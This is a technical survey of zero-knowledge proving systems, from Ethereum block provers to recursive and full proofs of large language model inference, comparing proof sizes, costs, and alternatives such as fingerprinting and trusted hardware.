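Validators don't rely on any of these block proofs yet. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) describes a trial on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, in which OpenVM made more than 36,000 proofs using eight cards for each of two clients. The Foundation's engineer, Tau Lepton, told validators to keep running their usual software and not to use the proofs when deciding which blocks to accept.

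The time limit may also be tighter than 12 seconds. *L1-zkEVM Roadmap 2026* gives a prover 1 to 2 seconds under Ethereum's earlier rules and 6 to 9 seconds after a planned change that separates building a block from proposing it. OpenVM's average proving time fits the longer window, but its slowest blocks may take too long to prove.

### Security reviews of the block provers

Most of this speed came before a thorough security analysis. Many zkVMs set their parameters by the conjectures about error-correcting codes that researchers disproved in 2025. Kadianakis warns that a system advertised with 100 bits of security might have only 80. The Foundation therefore set deadlines for 2026:

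- By the end of February, teams were to enter all their circuits into a common security calculator.
- By the end of May, they were to reach 100 bits without conjectures, with proofs of at most 600 KiB and a sketch of why their recursion is sound.
- By the end of December, they are to reach 128 bits, with proofs of at most 300 KiB and a formal argument for the soundness of the recursion.

Shorter proofs trade off against higher security. The Ethereum Foundation's *Towards a zkVM architecture whitepaper* (2026) asks teams to document the circuits, the recursion and the final proof precisely enough for independent review. Recursion has its own requirement because each team connects its circuits differently, with a lot of custom code. In *zkEVM Security Sprint*, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026) link this documentation to the last two deadlines.

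OpenVM has some of the stronger guarantees. *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension* (Sun, 2026) reports 100 bits of provable security and a machine-checked proof that the instruction circuits match the official RISC-V specification. That proof rules out missing equations in the instruction circuits, but the circuits that merge proofs need a separate argument.

Testing is also becoming more systematic. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* presents a tool for differential fuzzing, which runs random inputs through several implementations and looks for disagreements. This method can miss errors that the implementations share. SP1, Pico and OpenVM have all used the same proof library, Plonky3, and the Ethereum Foundation considers it risky for all zkVMs to depend on one library.

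In October 2026, Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin said the speed race was over and asked teams to focus on security. CoinTurk's *Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum’da hız yarışının bittiğini açıkladı* lists his three goals for formal verification: a proof that the circuits match Ethereum's specification, a strict limit on how much proving a block can require, and the security of the proof system itself. The Block's *'It's really not just a blockchain anymore'* (2026) reports that recursive hash-based proofs should enter Ethereum's core rules only after an upgrade planned for 2027.

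Smaller networks have moved sooner. Pickles, the recursion framework behind the DeepSeek system, already runs on the Mina blockchain. LayerZero built its Zero blockchain around the Jolt Pro prover, which proves order matching and trade settlement. The Block's *LayerZero developing hash-based prover to add second post-quantum path* (2026) gives Zero's launch date as 30 November 2026. Jolt Pro uses a lattice-based commitment, Akita. LayerZero is adding a hash-based alternative that it expects to be at least as fast but produce longer proofs.

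### What ZK-DeepSeek actually proved

ZK-DeepSeek is the integer version of DeepSeek-V3 in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*. It is the most ambitious attempt to apply a merging tree to a large language model. The design covers the entire model, but the evaluation covers single components. All the times below are for 24 tokens on a workstation with one desktop processor:

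| Component | Data | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 24 × 7,168 | 4,823 s |
| Normalization before attention | 24 × 7,168 | 9,941 s |
| Normalization of the queries | 24 × 1,536 | 4,970 s |
| Position encoding of the queries | 24 × 8,192 | 19,275 s |
| Softmax | 24 × 3,072 | 39,456 s |
| Sigmoid for expert selection | 24 × 256 | 2,874 s |
| Choice of experts | 24 × 256 | 2,447 s |
| One matrix product | 24 × 7,168 by 7,168 × 512 | 204,138 s |

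Each component's final proof is 32 to 36 KB and takes about a third of a second to check. The recursion works as intended, since the proof doesn't grow with the component. But the eight proofs took 80 hours in total, and the matrix product is only one of eleven in each attention block. The evaluation doesn't include a complete layer.

When the pieces are too small, merging their proofs can take longer than proving the computation itself. The prover cuts the embedding into 768 segments of 224 numbers each. Proving a segment takes 2.44 seconds, so all 768 take about 1,870 seconds. The remaining 2,950 seconds go into 767 merges, at almost 4 seconds each.

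The matrix product is split into 32,768 segments of only 112 weights each. The prover takes about 6 seconds to prove and merge each segment, and these weight proofs account for 95 per cent of the total time. At that rate, the workstation would need more than a thousand years to cover all 671 billion weights. Larger segments would help, as the two normalization results suggest. According to the paper, a graphics-card version should be several orders of magnitude faster.

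The provider could also prove the weights once and reuse the result. Each new request would then take about 9,200 seconds of work on this matrix product, plus the work of adding the extra protection that reuse requires.

### Short recursive proofs of simpler networks

Cong and colleagues used recursion to prove inference through a complete network with 1.07 billion parameters. Each of its 1,024 layers multiplies a vector of 1,024 numbers by a square matrix, adds another vector and applies a sigmoid function. On a server with 64 virtual processors, the prover took 2,091 seconds, about 590 times as long as running the network. The proof is 99 KB long and takes 0.17 seconds to check.

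The depth of the network hardly affects the length of the proof. Going from 16 layers to 1,024 adds 12 KB to a proof of about 87 KB. For comparison, a NanoZK bundle grows by roughly 7 KB with every layer.

The proving time breaks down as follows:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Committing to intermediate values | 733 s |
| Reducing the claim to single matrix operations | 219 s |
| Proving that the reduction was correct | 775 s |
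| Proving the hashes for the Fiat–Shamir transform | 338 s |
| Opening the commitments | 25 s |

The two recursive proofs take slightly more than half the total time. Both use Groth16, a pairing-based proof system, which ran without its option for parallel processing. Their share should fall once the prover uses all 64 processors for them. Groth16 also keeps the proof short, but it requires a secret setup for each circuit and isn't secure against quantum computers.

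This network is much easier to prove than a language model of the same size. It has no attention, softmax or normalization, and it uses each weight only once because it processes a single vector, whereas a language model multiplies the same weights by one vector per token. Memory is another limit, since the prover needed 87 GB and its memory use grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A network with 32 billion parameters would need about 2.6 TB. Cong and colleagues suggest adding commitments between groups of layers to reduce the memory, but this would make the proof longer and slower to check.

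The International Association for Cryptologic Research awarded Cong and colleagues' code its "Functional" badge. The badge confirms that reviewers could use the software, but it isn't a security audit.

The case for recursion is even stronger for training, which repeats one procedure many times. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proves the training of a recurrent network with 12 million parameters, which reads a text one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward. Each training iteration takes 70.1 seconds to prove, including the forward pass, gradient computation and weight update, so a thousand iterations would take almost 20 hours. The final proof is 165 KB and takes 20 milliseconds to check, however many iterations it covers. Li and Fan report that their prover is 8.5 times as fast as a baseline that uses incrementally verifiable computation, and that it uses 11.6 times less memory.

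A faster prover for one iteration doesn't show whether recursion works for large transformers. SUMMER's network is about a tenth the size of GPT-2 Small and has no attention layers. ZKTorch handled larger models by folding, but its client still has to check the merges.

### Why block provers are slow on neural networks

On a benchmark for small processors, Axiom measured a zkVM proving 19.4 million instructions per second with one graphics card and 964 million with 64. At the single-card rate, 16 cards could prove about 1.5 billion instructions in 4.7 seconds, so a typical Ethereum block probably takes on the order of a billion instructions.

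Running a language model takes far more instructions than a block does. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters does about 10^13 multiplications, each with an addition, to process 2,048 tokens. A simple RISC-V loop uses at least four instructions for each multiplication and its addition: two to load the numbers, one to multiply and one to add. That makes at least 4×10^13 instructions, as many as in tens of thousands of blocks. The 64 cards would take more than 11 hours to prove them.

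Provers designed for neural networks avoid most of this work. Sable's proof of Qwen2.5-32B covers about 1.3×10^14 multiplications and takes 92.5 seconds on one card, or 1.4 trillion multiplications per second. OpenVM, also on one card, proves instructions at about 1/70,000 of that rate, and it needs several instructions for each multiplication. The difference between the cards is far too small to explain the gap.

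Most of the difference comes from how much data each prover commits to. For every instruction, a zkVM records the position in the program, the operands, the result and the memory addresses, which takes dozens of field elements. Sable's prover uses sumcheck for entire matrix products instead of recording each multiplication, so it commits to only one field element per 1,100 multiplications.

Axiom lists verifiable AI among the uses of OpenVM, and the Ethereum Foundation notes that several zkVM teams see provable inference as another market. A zkVM could have a precompile that proves matrix products by sumcheck. The precompile would do nearly all the arithmetic, and the virtual machine would mainly organize the proof. The designer would still need efficient ways to prove the softmax, the normalization and the rounding, so most of the work of building a neural-network prover would remain.

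Memory also needs a different design. A 32-bit RISC-V program can address only 4 GB, while 7 billion weights take 7 GB even at one byte each. OpenVM 2.1 removes that limit by supporting 64-bit programs. But a zkVM still has to prove every memory access, which a matrix circuit can avoid for the weights by opening their commitment directly.

Activations are the larger problem. Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on a Gemma 3 model with only 270 million parameters, and main memory use rose from 60 GB for 64 tokens to 260 GB for 1,024. Sanjaya and colleagues showed for GPT-2 that splitting the model helps with this. Splitting is also the part of the block provers' design that transfers best. Each card could keep the weights of a few layers and receive only the boundary activations.

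All of Ethereum's validators check the same block proof, so they all benefit from one large computation. A chat service would need a separate proof for each reply, usually for a single client. Blocks are also public, so their proofs don't have to hide anything, whereas a provider with a closed model has to protect its weights in every proof.

### What faster hardware could change

Specialized chips have made individual steps of proving much faster, but the whole proof rarely speeds up as much. Xia and colleagues give the example of Chimera, which makes sumcheck nearly eight times as fast on a graphics card. The whole proof becomes only 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, because the commitments then take most of the time.

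Neural-network provers have no single slow step that a chip could take over. In the measurements by Xia and colleagues, the largest share depends on the system and the length of the text:

- In zkLLM, recomputing the model in field arithmetic takes 44 per cent of the time at 2,048 tokens. A chip that made everything else instantaneous would speed up the proof by at most 2.3 times.
- In ZKTorch, making commitments takes 56 per cent for a small network block.
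- In Expander, a prover based on GKR, sumchecks take 80 to 85 per cent for one transformer block.
- In VeriLoRA, which proves a step of fine-tuning, opening commitments takes 47 per cent at 64 tokens but only 26 per cent at 2,048.

In VeriLoRA, opening the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 11.5 seconds regardless of text length, while the time to open the intermediate values rises from 6 to 55 seconds as the text gets longer. Reusing work on the weights therefore saves the largest share of the opening time when the text is short.

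Software changes can also cancel each other out. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that should have saved time. Two did, but the other two added almost as much time as the first two saved, so the total fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

The need for memory is the clearer reason to use better hardware. One fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model did not fit on a 40 GB card but finished in 327 seconds on an 80 GB card. Moving data took at most 8 per cent of the time in Xia and colleagues' measurements, so a provider gains more from a card that can hold the whole job than from a faster connection to a smaller one. Splitting the model and merging the proofs solves the memory problem in software, but the merges require extra computation.

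We can't infer much about language models from the tests of special chips. Of the 20 accelerator designs in the review, only three were tested on neural networks, all of them image networks. Provers also change so quickly that a chip built for one method can be out of date before it ships. Within a few years, many designers switched from 256-bit fields to small ones and from elliptic curves to hashes. Existing AI hardware is more adaptable. TensorZKP uses a graphics card's matrix units for field arithmetic and reports a 36-fold speedup over ordinary code on the card, although not for a neural network.

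A specialized chip makes more sense for the recursive layers alone, because they always do the same few operations. UniZK presents a chip design for the hash-based prover Plonky2 and reports an average speedup of 46 times over a graphics card. But the first recursive layer would account for only about a tenth of Sable's proving time, and a chip for recursion wouldn't speed up the main proof.

### Which combinations exist

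The table compares the main systems. The zkVMs' targets come from the Ethereum Foundation's deadlines, and "post-quantum" means that the system avoids elliptic curves.

| System and date | Largest computation | Time and hardware | Final proof | Recursion or folding | Zero knowledge | Post-quantum | Use or review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pico Prism, October 2025 | Ethereum blocks | 6.9 s on average, 64 GPUs | 300 KiB target | yes | not needed | yes | tests on real blocks |
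| SP1 Hypercube, 2025 | Ethereum blocks | 99.7% under 12 s, 16 GPUs | 300 KiB target | yes | not needed | yes | tests on real blocks |
| OpenVM 2.0 Beta, 2026 | Ethereum blocks | 4.7 s on average, 16 GPUs | 300 KiB target | yes | not needed | yes | test network, partly verified |
| ZK-DeepSeek, 2025 | one matrix product | 57 hours, one CPU | 32–36 KB | yes | yes | no | research code |
| Cong and colleagues, 2025 | simple network, 1.07 billion parameters | 35 minutes, 64 virtual CPUs | 99 KB | yes | yes | no | code passed artifact review |
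| SUMMER, 2025 | training, 12 million parameters | 70 s per iteration | 165 KB | yes | yes | unclear | research paper |
| ZKTorch, 2025 | LLaMA-2-7B, one token | 44 minutes, 64 threads | 22.85 MB | folding | yes | no | research code |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 13 minutes, one GPU | under 200 kB | no | yes | no | research code |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s, one GPU | 134.8 MiB | planned | no | yes | research code |
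| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 × 1,024 tokens | 223 s, one GPU | 18.8 MB | no | yes | yes | prototype, partly verified |

A single zero-knowledge proof of a very large model's inference exists, but it is 18.8 MB and takes 21 seconds to check. Recursion has produced proofs of about 100 KB that a client can check in a fraction of a second, but for networks much simpler than a language model. Ethereum's provers show that recursive merging works at high speed and large scale, but the data they handle doesn't need to be hidden.

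zkLLM comes closest to a short zero-knowledge proof of a large model, and it does so without recursion. Its public code is less complete than those figures suggest. Xia and colleagues tested a later version that still needs a live verifier and doesn't tie the proved claim to the values of the weights, so a proof remains valid after someone changes them. That version leaves out the very link that would show which model ran.

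No published system appears to combine a large language model, zero knowledge, post-quantum security and a proof well under a megabyte. FlashProve lacks only the short proof. Its developers could get one by turning the verifier into a circuit, as Solberg plans for Sable.

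## What a single proof of full inference would establish

If FlashProve's developers used recursion to give every reply one short zero-knowledge proof, a client could still conclude only what the proof's statement covers. Recursion shortens a proof but does not make it prove anything more, so a short proof about one generated token would not cover the rest of the reply.

### The parts of a full inference

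A proof of full inference has to cover everything that determines the reply:

- The complete tokenized prompt. The model reads token numbers, so the client has to convert its text into tokens itself. It also needs any system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider puts before the client's text. A Sable proof about a sequence with a hidden beginning concerns a different input, and the client rejects it.
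- Every generated token. If the proof covers only one, the provider can write the others as it likes.
- The keys and values that attention reads from earlier tokens, including any that the provider cached.
- The rule that picks each token from the model's scores, with its random seed if it has one.
- The stopping rule, without which the provider can cut the reply short.

The three provers with the widest coverage differ on these points:

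| Part | Sable | FlashProve | DeepProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | all | one by default, all in an optional mode | all |
| Keys and values | recomputed in one pass | recomputed in one pass | follow from checking the finished text |
| Random sampling | yes | no | outside its definition of full inference |
| Stopping rule | yes | no | outside its definition of full inference |

Gailly and colleagues define full inference as all the tokens generated for a prompt. Only Sable's statement covers everything on the longer list above for a single request.

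Without a rule for sampling, a provider could pick any token and claim that chance selected it. In Sable, the seed depends on the client's random number, the prompt, the weight commitment and the settings, and it determines a random number for every position. Suppose three candidate tokens have sampling weights 5, 3 and 2, and the random number, scaled to the range 0 to 9, is 6. The first token covers 0 to 4, the second 5 to 7 and the third 8 and 9, so the model has to output the second. For 16 generated tokens, this adds 304 lookups to the proof's existing total of about 108 billion. The server can still refuse to answer until a client's number leads to a seed that suits the provider, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

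Within one reply, cached keys and values need no separate proof, because the prover checks the finished text instead of following its generation token by token. Gailly and colleagues explain that following the generation would need either a circuit that grows with the square of the text's length or circuits for memory that require a lot of computation.

Conversations are harder to prove because each reply depends on all earlier messages, so a Sable proof of the tenth reply starts again from the first message. If every exchange adds 400 tokens, the ten proofs cover 22,000 tokens in total, although the conversation has only 4,000. Linking each proof to the committed cache of the previous one would avoid this repetition.

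### Integer replies and floating-point replies

Sable and FlashProve prove integer models, while providers normally serve floating-point ones. FlashProve's developers compared 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's choices. Ticong reports that none matched the integer model's highest-scoring token at every position. The developers scored these replies without making full proofs, and a mismatch doesn't mean another model wrote the text.

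According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original rank different next tokens first at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of text and 9.4 per cent in another. If mismatches were independent, even at the lower rate only about one 100-token reply in 1,100 would match throughout. The two models probably match more often on their own replies than on the encyclopedia text in this test, but long exact matches would still be uncommon.

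A provider that wants to prove its replies therefore has to generate them with the integer model or rely on a looser check. FlashProve's optional mode is a looser check that accepts some lower-scoring tokens. Ticong notes that passing it doesn't establish how the text was generated. A different model might well write a reply that passes.

Solberg chose to serve the integer model and wrote an engine for it. With one request at a time, the engine generates tokens about as fast as FP8, a common 8-bit floating-point format. With 32 requests at once, it reaches 79 per cent of FP8's speed and takes 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

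The integer versions are also somewhat less accurate than the 16-bit originals. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| Model | Rise in perplexity | Same top token | MMLU, 16-bit | MMLU, integer | GSM8K, 16-bit | GSM8K, integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3% | 86.3% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 88.6% | 88.0% |
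| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% | 82.4% | 81.8% | 80.4% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.9% | 88.7% | 79.6% | 78.0% | 92.7% | 91.4% |

FP8 stays much closer to the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, it raises perplexity by 0.7 per cent and leaves 95.5 per cent of next tokens unchanged.

The test scores fall by less than two points, but behaviour can change in ways the scores don't measure. On GSM8K, the integer Qwen3-32B opened 527 of its 1,319 answers in an informal step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the 16-bit version. An evaluator who tested the 16-bit version would have tested a slightly different system from the one the proofs cover.

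More precise arithmetic would recover part of the loss. Storing attention's queries and keys in 12 bits instead of 8 removes 37 per cent of the perplexity gap for Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg estimates that the change would make proofs take 1.3 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long for 16,384.

An integer model can also fail to produce any output, because its rules are undefined when a value leaves the permitted range. Solberg found no input that caused this in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause trouble, but someone who knows the weights could still search for one. Song raises a related objection for closed models, which is that each time the provider can't produce a proof, the failure discloses a little about the hidden activations.

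### Proving time compared with serving time

For Qwen2.5-32B, proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with the integer engine, and about 90 times as long as computing them with FP8. If the graphics card rents for $2.50 an hour, a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, proving takes only 17 to 21 times as long as computing, mainly because the engine generates that model's tokens slowly. Compared with processing the prompt alone, proving again takes 41 times as long.

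Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times per graphics card across runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The baseline is vLLM, a widely used serving program, running the same model in FP8 on eight H100s.

Both comparisons mostly involve reading prompts, which a graphics card does quickly because it processes many tokens at once. Generating text takes longer per token, so the overhead depends on the length of the reply and on how many requests the provider batches together. At Sable's measured speed, proving a 4,096-token prompt with a 512-token reply would take about 104 seconds. The engine needs about 20 seconds to answer this request alone, so the proof would take about 5 times as long as the answer. In a batch of 32, the engine spends only 2.4 seconds per request, and the ratio rises to 43. The higher ratio is more realistic for busy providers because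 they batch their requests.

Recursion can't lower any of these factors because it starts from a finished base proof.

### One million replies a day

Suppose a provider sends one million replies a day, and each fills FlashProve's 1,024-token window together with its prompt. The provider would use the optional mode, which covers every token at the same speed. At the published rates, the daily totals are:

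- 1,000,000 × 18.78 MB, or about 18.8 TB of proofs;
- 1,000,000 × 21 seconds, or about 5,800 hours of checking on single CPU threads;
- 1.024 billion tokens at 110 per second, which is 9.3 million seconds of proving and keeps about 108 H100s busy around the clock.

By the overheads above, processing the same text without proofs would occupy only one or two H100s.

If every client checks its own reply, the first two totals are spread over a million computers. Each client downloads 19 MB and waits about 21 seconds, which is acceptable for an important document but tiresome in a chat. An auditor checking every reply would need to store all the proofs and keep about 243 CPU threads running continuously.

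A recursive layer would mostly reduce these two totals. If it cut each proof to 100 KB and each check to 0.2 seconds, roughly what Cong and colleagues achieved for their much simpler network, the provider would send 0.1 TB of proofs a day, and checking them would take 56 hours. If the extra layer took a tenth as long as the base proof, as in Solberg's estimate for Sable, the number of H100s needed would rise from 108 to about 119. FlashProve's verifier differs from Sable's, so the real figure for FlashProve could be higher or lower.

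Recursion could also produce one proof for the whole day. The provider would put a salted hash of each prompt and reply into a Merkle tree, and the final proof would show that every entry came from a correct inference. A tree for a million replies has 20 levels, so each client would need the shared proof, its own salt and 20 hashes (640 bytes). Clients wouldn't see each other's text, as they would with a batched Sable proof. But they would have to wait for the provider to close the batch, and the provider would still have to make and merge all the base proofs.

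A third benefit is that a single proof would hide the model's architecture, which FlashProve reveals. But clients would then have to rely on someone else to check that the hidden circuits describe a proper model.

### What the proofs could be used for

A proof of full inference would let customers detect a substituted model or altered text, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Infobae lists four uses from the company's material. Outside evaluators could confirm that the public gets the model they tested, operators could detect a compromised server, and a business could show which model did a security analysis. Regulators could require companies to serve only approved models, and ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* notes that they wouldn't need to see the weights or the hardware.

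Developers have their own reason to build such systems. *AViD Workshop 2026* argues that proofs protect a deployed model against insiders and tampering, and it quotes Anthropic's earlier public commitment to build a prototype.

An evaluator could test a model whose commitment is C_W and receive proofs during the tests. If customers later receive proofs for the same C_W, the test results apply to the weights that serve them. As Ticong warns, the evaluator and the customers have to get the commitment from a trusted source other than the provider.

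The most ambitious use is to verify limits on the pace of AI development. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes the company's view that provable inference has implications for such pacing and for auditors and regulators. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives examples of rules that the United States, China and other countries might agree on. Developers would register a commitment to every training checkpoint with an independent body, without revealing the checkpoint itself. They would also need approval before deploying any model, even internally.

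Proofs of inference could show that particular replies came from an approved model, but not that the developer ran no other model, because the developer decides which replies get a proof. An unapproved model running on an internal server would not appear in the proofs. A regulator can refuse to accept unproved replies from a public service, but inspectors looking for a secret programme would need a record of all the computation or all the traffic.

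A valid proof also gives no assurance that the reply is true or harmless. If the committed model gives a false medical answer, the proof of that answer verifies like any other. Proofs also verify for a harmful reply to a manipulative prompt, or a reply from a model with a backdoor inserted during training. According to Song, verifiable inference does not cover backdoors in the weights or the truth of information that the model gets from external tools. Ticong likewise leaves accuracy, safety and suitability to separate evaluations.

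There are also practical reasons for caution. ENTER.CO calls FlashProve a laboratory tool because of its overhead. According to Ticong, FlashProve's public repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact. Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in Claude. Other published speeds can be hard to assess. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a preprint that reports 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one core but doesn't describe the experimental setup.

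### Alternatives to a full proof

Less demanding methods give up part of the guarantee or require trust in someone else:

| Method | What a successful check shows | Who can check | Extra work for the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | the committed integer model gave this reply | anyone | tens of times the serving time |
| FlashProve-Next | cheating stayed below a public threshold | anyone | grows with the number of samples |
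| Sampled trace openings | the opened values are consistent | anyone who may see them | milliseconds |
| Proofs of selected layers | those layers are correct | anyone | grows with the share proved |
| Rerunning the model | the reply or its fingerprint matches | holders of the weights and prompt | very little |
| Trusted hardware | approved software ran on a genuine chip | anyone who trusts the chip maker | no proof to compute |

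Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next to check the floating-point model that the provider actually serves. The serving program runs almost as usual while the system records the tensors that pass between operations. The provider then commits to these tensors, and a hash selects random blocks of the computation and random tokens to check.

For each chosen block, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded input and compares it with the recorded output. The permitted difference depends on how the number format rounds. For a single number stored in bf16, a 16-bit format, the relative error may be at most 1/256. If the exact result is 100.2, a recorded value of 100 passes and 101 fails. Every block starts from recorded values, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. Song tested about 1.85 million blocks of matrix products on five models and found no false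 rejections.

At the default settings, the proof checks 105 samples from each of three pools: the computation for the prompt, the computation for the reply, and the generated tokens. If half of a pool is bad, all 105 samples miss the bad part with probability 2^−105. A provider that can try 2^64 times would then succeed with a probability of about 2^−41.

This guarantee applies only if a provider skips at least half of the computation or replaces at least half of the tokens. It does not cover a provider that stays just below that threshold, even in every reply. Smaller cheats are also easier to hide by retrying. If a tenth of a pool is bad, all the samples miss it about once in 64,000 attempts, and the provider can get new samples by changing a random salt. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by 6.6.

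Song also found that a provider could cheat by skipping a layer and recording zeros throughout, because multiplying any weight matrix by zero correctly gives zero. In one test, this saved 38 per cent of the computation, but only about 0.01 per cent of the computation counted as bad. Under the revised rule, a block counts as bad if certain blocks that feed it, up to three levels back, are bad.

A provider could still use a larger version of the trick. In an 80-layer model, it could set the prompt's activations to zero after layer 6 and skip 92 per cent of the prompt's computation, yet only about 4 per cent would count as bad. Song considers this attack too exotic to cover, and nobody has measured how much it would harm the replies. But the saving is large enough to make that exclusion a serious gap if a provider is determined to save money.

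FlashProve-Next is better at handling the difference between integer and floating-point models than at reducing proving time. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds on one graphics card, with 153 samples and a lower security level. Sable proves a model about fifty times as large in a fifth of that time, but without zero knowledge. Song's faster prover also lacks a finished zero-knowledge argument. In a narrower test with public weights, proving took 1.49 seconds for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

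Opening parts of the computation without a zero-knowledge proof takes far less work. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider records the computation in a Merkle tree and opens entries along random paths. For ResNet-18 and Llama-2-7B, this reduced proving times from minutes to milliseconds. A path from the reply back to the prompt crosses every layer, so it would expose a provider that swapped an entire activation, but it could miss a change to a few entries. Plain openings also disclose data, because a client needs 5,120 activations and 5,120 weights to recompute one entry of a product with an inner dimension of 5,120. The method makes sense where the client is allowed to see these values and a provider caught cheating once faces a heavy penalty.

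Lim and Yong's audit of Llama-2-70B, which proved five of 163 parts, has a similar economic logic. If one part is false, five parts chosen at random have about a 3 per cent chance of including it. A provider that cheats like this on 100 replies has about a 96 per cent chance of being caught at least once. However, the client or another outside party has to choose the parts. If a Fiat–Shamir hash chooses them, a provider can retry until the five parts miss the false one, and even with half of the parts false it would need only about 32 attempts. Proving selected layers also still uses the integer model, and Lim and Yong's prototype is not zero-knowledge.

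Anyone who has the weights can run the model again instead of checking a proof. Sable's engine processes a 4,096-token request in 1.86 seconds, about a tenth of the time it takes to check the proof. Sable currently suits only open-weight models, so its proofs mainly help clients without a graphics card, or people who want lasting evidence that others can check.

Rerunning a model in floating point doesn't give identical numbers, so auditors compare fingerprints of the activations. *TOPLOC* stores 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. Fingerprints for a million 1,024-token replies would take up about 8.3 GB, compared with 18.8 TB for FlashProve's proofs. In the paper's tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm.

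Such tests can't cover every attack a provider might design, and the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems warns that cheaters can fool statistical fingerprints. Under its own protocol, CommitLLM, the provider runs an open-weight model on graphics cards as usual and commits to the inference so that it can be audited later. Closed models would need an auditor with access to the weights and the client's text, and the public would have to trust that auditor.

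Trusted hardware comes closest to ordinary serving, because the provider can keep its floating-point model and doesn't have to compute a proof. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) takes this approach. Song objects that the client has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, and that the scheme works only on certain processors. A business that already trusts its chip supplier may find those conditions easier to accept than a seventyfold overhead.

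Rival governments may not have a chip maker that both trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device that records fingerprints of everything entering or leaving a computing cluster. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical cables, and the two sides jointly generate any random numbers they need, so neither has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Developing a demonstration device is expected to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. Inspectors could compare the recorded traffic with the replies that have proofs to look for replies the operator left out.
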